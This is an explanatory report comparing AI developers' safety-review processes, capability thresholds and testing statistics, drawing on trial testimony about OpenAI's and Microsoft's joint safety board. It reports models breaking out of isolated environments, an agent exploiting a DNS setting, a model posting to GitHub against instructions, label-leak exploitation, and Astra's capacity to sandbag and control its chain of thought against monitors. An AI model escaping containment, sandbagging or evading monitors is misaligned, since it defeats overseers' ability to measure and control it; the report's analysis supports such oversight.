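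Murati's testimony does not rule out a weaker form of Molo's claim. Peters reports that the model went through the board, but not when, how thorough the review was or what the reviewers decided. Murati's words are consistent with a review that was hurried or finished after the release, though she did not suggest either.

If the model did get a full review, OpenAI's "not a big deal" is easier to understand, because the attempt to skip the review failed. Schizer took the opposite view of the conduct Molo described. He said a board of directors could not accept a chief executive releasing the model without a review and falsely telling others that none was necessary, even if the model turned out to be safe. Part of his objection would still apply under Murati's version, in which the release was proper but the statement was false.

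The trial testimony is useful evidence about the safety board, but a verdict in the case would not be a finding about the board. Musk's central claim was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, and he sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. A jury could decide that claim either way without deciding whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a review.

### Joint or internal?

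Press reports of the trial often describe the safety board as OpenAI's own. Peters and TechCrunch both call it the company's board, and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, calls it an "internal safety board". If OpenAI had a separate body with a similar name, the GPT-4 Turbo dispute might not have involved Microsoft.

Coverage of the India test shows why these descriptions are poor evidence. TechCrunch called the body that should have reviewed Microsoft's test "the company's Deployment Safety Board," while Roose described it as a joint effort with Microsoft. Reporters covering a trial about OpenAI seem to have shortened the description. Dupré was also relying on The Verge's report of the testimony, so "internal" is probably her word rather than Murati's.

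In their testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, the witnesses probably meant the joint board. The best evidence is the abbreviation "DSB" in Sutskever's memo, which matches the name both companies gave the board in October 2023, within weeks of the memo. But none of the reported testimony mentions Microsoft taking part in the review, and OpenAI's staff may have handled some of the board's work alone. If the witnesses did mean the joint board, a decision to skip it would have denied Microsoft its say and removed a check on Altman.

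### Enforcement and oversight

The India test went ahead without the safety board's approval, so the model could evidently run without it. Once Microsoft had a model's weights, its engineers could presumably add the model to Bing whether or not the reviewers had finished. The board had to rely on people to ask for its approval, and in this case, if Kokotajlo is right, it didn't learn that they had failed to ask until users complained.

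With GPT-4 Turbo, the process depended on Murati. She was senior enough to question the chief executive's claim that the lawyers had waived the review, knew whom to ask, and had the authority to send the model for review anyway. A more junior employee might well have accepted the claim.

The directors were in an even weaker position. Toner learned about the GPT-4 features because she asked for documents. McCauley learned about the India test from a chance conversation, and the independent directors learned about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute from screenshots that Murati had passed to Sutskever. None of these accounts describes the safety board itself reporting a problem to the directors. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence in the information they were receiving, and TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led them to dismiss Altman. The communication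 problem extended beyond safety reviews. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with them.

These cases are a poor basis for judging all of the safety board's work, because a review that went normally would have given employees nothing to leak and lawyers little reason to ask about it. Outsiders don't know the total number of reviews, so they cannot work out how often reviews failed. Even for GPT-4's own pre-launch review, they cannot tell whether the reviewers demanded changes.

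Kokotajlo said more generally that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The reviewers may have been too lenient, developers may have fixed problems before submitting a model, or the models of 2022 and 2023 may not have been dangerous enough to hold back. Choosing between these explanations would require the review documents, which the companies have kept private.

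## How is a threshold defined, and how is a model tested against it?

Microsoft and OpenAI never published the thresholds for sending a model to their joint board. Each now publishes its own thresholds, as do Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so outsiders can compare what the four companies count as dangerous and how they check for it.

OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks, though the company said in August that it would revise the document. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Microsoft's current framework dates from February. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

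### The wording of the thresholds

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without human help. | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. |
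| Anthropic | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. New weapons: can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | None alongside its thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Level 1: gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale". | Level 1: gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale. |
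| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift to an expert making a new threat, or to a medium-skilled person making a known one. Critical: meaningful uplift to an expert making a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person making a known one. | High: meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major flaws, or new and effective strategies for experts against hardened targets. |

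The labels do not match across companies. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft would use "medium-skilled" for much the same person, someone with a science or engineering education. A model that helps a science graduate make a known pathogen is therefore High at both companies. If it also helps people without that education, it becomes Critical at Microsoft but stays High at OpenAI, whose Critical level concerns new threats and full automation.

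The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's baseline has no generative AI. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools people have now, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

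A fixed baseline and a moving one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a competitor releases a free model that helps novices with laboratory work, and Microsoft then builds one that is equally good. The new model offers no uplift over today's tools but a great deal over those of 2021. Microsoft's method, which uses the moving baseline, avoids restricting a model for help that people can get elsewhere, but it also makes each dangerous release easier to justify after another company has made one.

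OpenAI considers competitors at a later stage, when it chooses safeguards. It may relax them if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. But it must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

#### Words that a test can settle

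Some of the threshold's wording can be tested directly. Testers can check whether an exploit runs, and they can test "without human intervention" by leaving the model to work alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, they could supervise for safety and validate the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research.

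"Many" and "hardened" are harder to settle. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, and experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra could break into real browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. Someone with a stricter definition of "hardened" or "many" could have read the same evidence differently.

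Whether uplift is "significant" or "meaningful" depends even more on judgement. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then comparing how many in each group succeed at a task. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it. That is an increase of five percentage points, or 50% in relative terms, but the four companies' definitions provide no way to decide whether it is significant. The task will also be a harmless stand-in, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon.

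*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague". It also objected to the word "automating", because a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though OpenAI's staff could still consider such help when they weigh the evidence.

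Thresholds for how independently a model can work use more numbers, because developers can measure tasks by how long they take a person. Microsoft's framework rates a model Low if it can complete basic tasks that take a person less than an hour, and High if it can do several days' worth of general work. Anthropic considers research automated if models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. These kinds of definitions fit the EU Code of Practice's call for measurable risk levels better than "meaningful uplift" does.

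### Microsoft's assessment, step by step

Microsoft starts with leading indicators, because in-depth testing of every model would be expensive and most of its models are nowhere near dangerous. It runs general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for six abilities that it regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
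- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

A benchmark must meet three conditions to enter this set. The best models must typically score under 70% on it, so that there is room to measure improvement. It must measure an advanced ability such as mathematical reasoning instead of an application such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough prompts to average out random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

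The 70% figure is a rule for choosing tests, not a pass mark, so a score of 71% does not by itself trigger anything. Microsoft promises a deeper assessment of any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" but does not specify a score that would trigger it.

Microsoft runs these benchmarks at several points from early training to just before deployment, so it can pause if a model improves sharply. To decide what to look for, it works with experts on "risk models", which describe how an attack might happen and which technical steps would be hardest. If a model clearly cannot manage one of those steps, testers can rule out that scenario early.

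General benchmarks detect specific dangers only indirectly. A model with unusually good training in virology might get ordinary scores on tests of mathematics and software. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful indicator for now but intends to move towards testing dangerous abilities directly as better tests become available.

#### The deeper assessment

At Microsoft, a model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to adversarial testing and systematic measurement. Testers record their assumptions, methods and results, along with any doubts about whether the tests are valid. Internal experts independent of the team that built the model decide whether to involve outside evaluators, who may test the model themselves or only review Microsoft's work.

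Elicitation is part of this stage. Testers may fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, improve its prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Microsoft says the effort should reflect the resources of the attackers it has in mind. A few weeks of skilled prompting might be enough to match what a criminal working alone could do, but a state could do much more.

Microsoft then carries out what it calls a "holistic risk assessment", which considers social and institutional factors, the model's uplift over existing tools, and the effect of possible safeguards in the finished system.

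#### Two scores

The model then gets a "pre-mitigation" score of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability. Microsoft can deploy a model scored low or medium with its ordinary protections, but a model scored high or critical needs further review and more safeguards.

Despite its name, the first score may already reflect some safeguards, because it is based on a holistic assessment that includes them. Similarly, a model that has the relevant knowledge but reliably refuses to answer might be rated Low for weapons, because the definition of Low includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about attacks. Testers could prevent this by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing before they test it. Microsoft's elicitation methods allow this, but the framework does not require it.

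After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again and must bring the score down to low or medium. If it cannot, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can reduce the risk. Refusals and monitoring do not remove an ability from the model, so the second score describes what users can get the model to do. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals, which is a good reason for Microsoft's rule that security must match the score from before the safeguards were added.

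### Fixed triggers and discretion

Microsoft's qualitative levels describe what a model could do without setting a test score. The company argues that this gives it "important flexibility" while the science of assessing these risks is young. A fixed score can become useless quickly. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A test like that would have met Microsoft's 70% condition in August but no longer met it by November.

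If a threshold isn't numerical, a developer can decide what counts as crossing it after seeing the results. When a model is commercially important and the evidence is mixed, staff may conclude that its uplift is real but not quite "meaningful", and outsiders have no published number to check that judgment against. Microsoft makes its executives responsible for checking that the assessment was a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. This gives some protection against careless work, but the executives work for the company that wants to release the model.

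Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. In the long run, it would prefer third parties to judge these arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar addition to the company's process called safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

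OpenAI's framework gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI can still reach a different conclusion from the one the score indicates, but it then has a discrepancy to explain. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most developers do.

Choosing triggers in advance helps outsiders only if they can see that the developer did so. For three new biology tests, OpenAI published the triggers in the same document as Astra's scores, called them preliminary and said it expected to change them. OpenAI began work on replacing the older tests before it started testing Astra, so there is no particular reason to suspect that it fitted the triggers to the results, but publishing them earlier would have removed the doubt.

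### From a score to a finding

OpenAI staff collect the automated results in a Capabilities Report for the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study with human participants. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a score above or below the trigger does not automatically determine whether a model is rated High.

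For example, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge as signs of whether Astra had reached the High level in biology, on the theory that practical troubleshooting is a major obstacle for novices.

| Test | Trigger | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
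| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The result of the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra's percentages work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers on the test's 60 questions. Counting those 16 as failures puts the model well below the trigger, but Astra may have withheld correct answers it could have given. OpenAI therefore counts all 16 as successes, which gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge.

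SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biology tests on Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. On the 60-question test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This score is also above the trigger, but the method assumes the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

Three of the four adjusted scores were over their triggers, so OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High "precautionarily" and said that laboratory studies might eventually change the conclusion. The evidence supports caution more than a firm conclusion, because OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests may have become too easy, and a model that can answer questions about laboratory work can't necessarily guide a novice through it.

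#### Where the triggers come from

Three of the four triggers are set at about the 80th percentile of expert scores, the score of someone who does better than roughly four in five of the experts tested. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. A percentile trigger has a clear meaning, but it can depend on very few people. The 36.4% trigger comes from 12 scientists, only two or three of whom would have scored higher, so it might have moved by several points if OpenAI had recruited a different dozen.

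For the Critical level, OpenAI cannot easily use human scores, because it wants to detect help with problems that are difficult even for experts. The new tests measure abilities such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, or which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. OpenAI chose the trigger scores for these tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was "difficult". On the protein test, the trigger is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. However, the trigger is an informed guess about how much ability at a harmless task would indicate dangerous ability at a harmful one.

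### Why developers "cannot rule out" a threshold

Showing that a model is dangerous is easier than showing that it is safe. One working attack on a hardened browser proves that a model can carry one out, but a hundred failed attempts prove only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

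Developers can therefore reach a third finding, that they cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI announced this finding about Critical cyber capability in Astra in August 2026, when it had preliminary results from only a few days of testing.

How strict a company is depends largely on what it does when it can't tell whether a model is dangerous. Requiring it to treat the model as dangerous protects the public, whereas letting it release the model until someone proves the danger protects the company and gives it little reason to test hard. OpenAI took the first approach in late 2025, when it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

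The drawback of this caution is that outsiders learn less about whether a new model is barely over the threshold or far beyond it. Once a company has High safeguards in place, it loses little by saying that it "cannot rule out" High for the next model, and doing so saves it the work of finding out.

#### A worked example

Chance alone can make it hard to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a company has 40 hacking tasks and will start a review if a model's success rate is 35% or more. The model solves 12 of them, or 30%, which is below the threshold. But the 40 tasks are a sample of those an attacker might give the model, and on another 40 the same model might have solved 9, or it might have solved 16, which would have triggered a review.

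A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, puts the ends of the range at

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate (0.30), n is the number of tasks (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Since it includes the 35% trigger, the test cannot show that the model is below it. A company concerned only about the upper end could use a less demanding one-sided limit, but that limit would still be about 43%.

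With 40 tasks, the whole interval would fall below 35% only if the model solved 8 or fewer, and above 35% only if it solved 20 or more. Any result from 9 to 19 is inconclusive. If the model kept solving 30% of the tasks, the company would need about 350 of them to rule out a rate of 35%.

Few tests of dangerous abilities are that large, because experts have to write and check the tasks. One of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability consists of 41 real bugs from its own experiments. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of the 41), which OpenAI reported as below its trigger for High. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so this test alone would rule out High only if the trigger were above 88%.

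Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but test writers often produce several tasks from the same material. OpenAI's 156 questions on unpublished protocols, for example, come from 52 protocols, three from each. A model that knows one technique well may get all three of its questions right, so the test provides less information than 156 independent questions would.

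### Weak elicitation and the safety buffer

A larger test reduces the error from chance but not the error from weak elicitation. With a basic prompt and no debugging tools, the company's model might solve only 8 of the 40 tasks. The upper end of the interval would then be just under 35%, and the company could report that it had ruled the threshold out. With better tools, the same model might solve 12 tasks, and the company could no longer rule the threshold out.

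Running more tasks would have made the mistake worse. If the model had solved 80 of 400 tasks with the same poor setup, the interval would have run from about 16% to 24%, and the company would have been very confident in a result that reflected its own testing more than the model's ability.

To prevent this, OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings, using versions that almost never refuse and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If it plans to release a model's weights, it should also test what further training could add, since anyone with the weights could do that training.

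A model's test result also depends on how many attempts it gets. A criminal who fails to break into a system can usually try again, so the success rate on the first attempt may understate the danger. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In practice, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so extra attempts help less than this. On a test of reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code), OpenAI allowed four attempts and counted a task as solved if any succeeded.

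Testers cannot be sure they have found the best way to draw out a model's abilities. New tools may appear after release, and thousands of users will try things that a small team did not. A safety buffer allows for this by setting the trigger below the level of ability the company fears.

Suppose the feared level in the worked example is a success rate of 50%, so the 35% trigger leaves a buffer of 15 points. The test cannot rule out that the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks has reached the trigger. But the top of the model's range is 45%, which is still below the feared level, so the buffer is large enough to cover the sampling error.

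It may not also cover weak elicitation. If skilled attackers could get 50% more successes out of the model, the top of the range would rise from 45% to 68%. To cover both errors, the company would have to start its review at 8 successes, a trigger of only 20%, and would then review many harmless models. That is tolerable if the trigger only starts an investigation, but a much bigger problem if it stops a release.

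Microsoft uses the term "safety buffer" in the heading of its rule on the second score but doesn't specify a margin. It may mean the requirement to reach medium or below, since medium is one step below high. OpenAI allows some lead time by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research. None of the three gives a calculation of how large a buffer should be.

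### Tests that stop working

As models improve, a test may become saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between them. Astra achieved its perfect ExploitBench score even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, so that test could not distinguish it from a stronger model. For the same reason, OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercises and another test that it once used to identify High cyber capability.

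A saturated test, meaning one that every new model passes, can still support a finding that a model is dangerous, but it can rarely show that a model is safe. If every new model passes an old set of biology questions, the developer must either treat them all as High or find better evidence. OpenAI has responded by writing harder tests, some based on unpublished experiments so that models cannot have seen the results in training.

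A model's exposure to a test's answers, known as contamination, can be difficult to spot. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled a different one from its training and used it to break into the same program. This success was poor evidence that Astra could work out an attack on an unfamiliar flaw.

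A test can also leak clues to its answers. In a biology test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a label in the computer environment that included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading records of what the models had done, and would not have found it from the scores alone.

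Contamination and leaked clues usually make a model look more capable than it is, which leads to unnecessary caution. Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, is more dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability.

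Developers have tried to detect such behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasoned there about how testers would grade or monitor it. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform without being caught, it could do so. This shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it chose to sandbag in its capability tests.

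The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Astra had two abilities that could help a model hide what it was doing. Astra followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. Without writing out any reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four. AISI did not test whether Astra evaded monitors in practice, and it warned that contamination might have inflated the mathematics result. Anthropic says in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

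One alternative to testing particular tasks is to measure a model's ability more generally. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to set common limits on the capabilities of very advanced systems, based on perplexity combined with other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer takes the probability the model gave to each piece of a text, given the pieces before it, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raises e to that average. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is attractive for tracking steady progress because, unlike an exam, it does not run out of difficult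 questions.

A perplexity score is much less directly tied to any particular harm, however, and does not show whether a model can write an exploit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' values to help establish a common measure, but calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

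## Which releases set off a review?

A capability threshold is of little use if nobody tests the model until after it has done harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A rule requiring a review before public release would not have applied to that model. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

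A review can also come too early. After a model passes, it may gain new tools, go through further training or lose a filter, and the old results then no longer describe what people are using.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses it internally, releases it, and later lets customers and partners adapt it. The table shows what three companies' published rules would require at each step. Microsoft's rules mainly require tests, while Anthropic's mainly require a published risk analysis.

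| Step | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests during and after pre-training, and after post-training | Tests at a chosen point if forecasts suggest a severe risk | No set point |
| Internal deployment | No separate rule | Safety review | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly higher risks |
| Limited outside test | Tests before deployment | Tests and safety review | Unclear |
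| General release | Tests before deployment | Tests and safety review | Analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| Update | Tests every six months, and after some material changes | Tests if ability rises unexpectedly | Report on all public models every three to six months |
| Fine-tuning by customers | New assessment may be due when the option opens | New review if the option makes old findings inapplicable | No separate rule |
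| Partner's product | No separate rule | No separate rule | Review of major contracts |
| Publication of weights | Not named, but may count as a material change | New review if old findings no longer apply | No separate rule |

It is less clear whether Google DeepMind would retest a Gemini model after adding a feature or training it further. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the company uses automated tests and specialist teams who attack its Gemini models, and that it assesses content safety separately from advanced capabilities. The article describes these methods but not when the company uses them.

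### Training

Microsoft runs its leading indicators during pre-training, when pre-training is complete, after post-training, and before deployment. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Microsoft reruns the indicators at least every six months.

A low score early in training is weak reassurance, because post-training can bring out abilities that the unfinished model did not show.

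OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on forecasts. If OpenAI expects that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it chooses a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) to test. The framework does not specify when that should be.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a more regular process, with three stages called research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so the first of these reviews comes when it is ready to leave research. Until then, OpenAI relies mostly on keeping the model off the internet and monitoring what it does.

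That isolation has failed once since the Hugging Face incident. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, the response was slow. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

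### Internal deployment

OpenAI tests a model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour before the model leaves research. After that, staff can use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse before this internal release that it uses for the public.

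This is stricter than the 2025 framework, which covers an agent used only inside the company if it is "significant" and substantially advances the capability frontier. Before large-scale internal deployment, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High in cybersecurity, but not for one rated High only in biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to internal deployment but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. The review between research and internal deployment appears in a blog post, which OpenAI can change without revising its framework.

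Even a careful review at this point can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI tested and then put into limited internal use. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways the tests had not caught. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. It posted to public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been instructed to use only Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited use.

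The episode is an argument both for and against internal deployment. Staff were exposed to a model that nobody fully understood, but otherwise customers might have been the first to encounter these failures. A small internal deployment that the company can quickly reverse works partly as another test. The case for internal deployment is much weaker once thousands of employees depend on the model and pausing it would stop their work.

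Internal use also carries risks that a review before public release does not address. Transformer points out that staff often test versions without the usual refusals, and a malicious insider could misuse them. Models also help build the next generation of models. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and a model with that role could covertly distort the experiments researchers use to judge its successor.

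Anthropic does have a rule for this stage, which requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. But the 30 days start with that determination, so staff may already have been using the model for some time. The rule also leaves out biological weapons, an omission that is easier to defend when only vetted staff can use the model.

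Anthropic's regular Risk Reports provide a second, later check. They must cover internal models that add significantly to these two risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, Anthropic must also consider whether its decisions to deploy such models since the last one still seem reasonable.

Microsoft's framework has no separate rule for internal deployment. The indicators Microsoft runs after post-training should identify a powerful model before many staff use it. But the framework requires these indicators "prior to deployment" without specifying whether internal use counts as deployment.

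### Limited tests and general release

A limited test exposes outsiders to a model while the developer is still learning about it. Microsoft's current framework lists phased release to trusted users among its safeguards for models with new or advanced abilities. This is sensible because a small group can reveal problems while the damage can still be contained. But it also tempts developers to start the test before the review, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India.

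OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, with no exemption for small trials. Before a wide release, OpenAI runs more safety and alignment tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews alerts from internal deployment to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

When Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If a publicly deployed model doesn't meet that threshold, the analysis can wait until the next Risk Report. It is unclear whether the rule covers a trial with a few chosen customers.

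The wait can be longer than the reporting interval because a Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that cut-off and published its next report six months after that one, the first Risk Report to cover the model would appear almost seven months after its release. The system card Anthropic publishes with a new model would give the public some information in the meantime, but not the overall assessment of risk.

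### Updates

Developers often release improved versions of a model, and reviewing each one from scratch would take testers' time away from more dangerous models. OpenAI's framework requires a review of an incremental update if its ability has risen "unexpectedly" and significantly. The same rule applies to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. If the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions derived from it.

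Someone has to test an update to discover an unexpected improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this problem by providing for "light touch" tests, which OpenAI can run after releasing an updated model. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run them "from time to time".

The same document has firmer rules for models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI must update its report on a model if there is good reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. That reason could be further post-training, a new integration into OpenAI's systems or a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code of Practice, or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

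Frontier models can change a lot in six months. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and published the system card for its successor in November. A review scheduled every six months is therefore useful mainly as a backstop for changes that nobody recognised as important.

Anthropic's original policy called for testing every three months, and Anthropic (2026) records that the company finished one round three days late. In response, the company extended the interval to six months in 2024, arguing that the delay had improved the tests and that a tight deadline encouraged rushed elicitation. That concern is fair, but doubling the interval gave the company far more extra time than a three-day delay seems to require.

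### Fine-tuning

When Microsoft fine-tunes a model itself, this triggers its leading indicators if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cut-off is therefore 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning that model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses only a sixth of the original computation, so this rule alone wouldn't trigger the indicators, even if the model became much better at writing exploits.

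If the model came from another developer that had not disclosed how much computation it used, Microsoft's default cut-off of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ would apply. The same fine-tuning would exceed that cut-off and trigger the indicators.

Not knowing how much computation went into training the original makes the rule stricter for this large model but looser for a small one. If another company had trained the original with 10²⁴ FLOP and disclosed the figure, the cut-off would be about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If it had kept the figure secret, Microsoft could use more than three times as much computation as the original training without reaching the default cut-off.

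Microsoft does not specify whether repeated rounds of fine-tuning count together. Two rounds of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would each use a fifth of the large model's original computation, for a total of two fifths.

Computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. A small, carefully chosen set of examples may weaken a model's refusals or improve one dangerous skill. Microsoft's rule is better for such cases because it requires a new deeper assessment after "material changes" to a deployed model's risks. Its examples are making fine-tuning available and significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability, neither of which requires a minimum amount of computation.

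However, that rule applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment, and a model with unremarkable indicators will not have had one. If Microsoft then fine-tuned that model for a dangerous task and stayed below the one-third cut-off, neither rule would apply, and the change might go unnoticed until the next six-monthly check.

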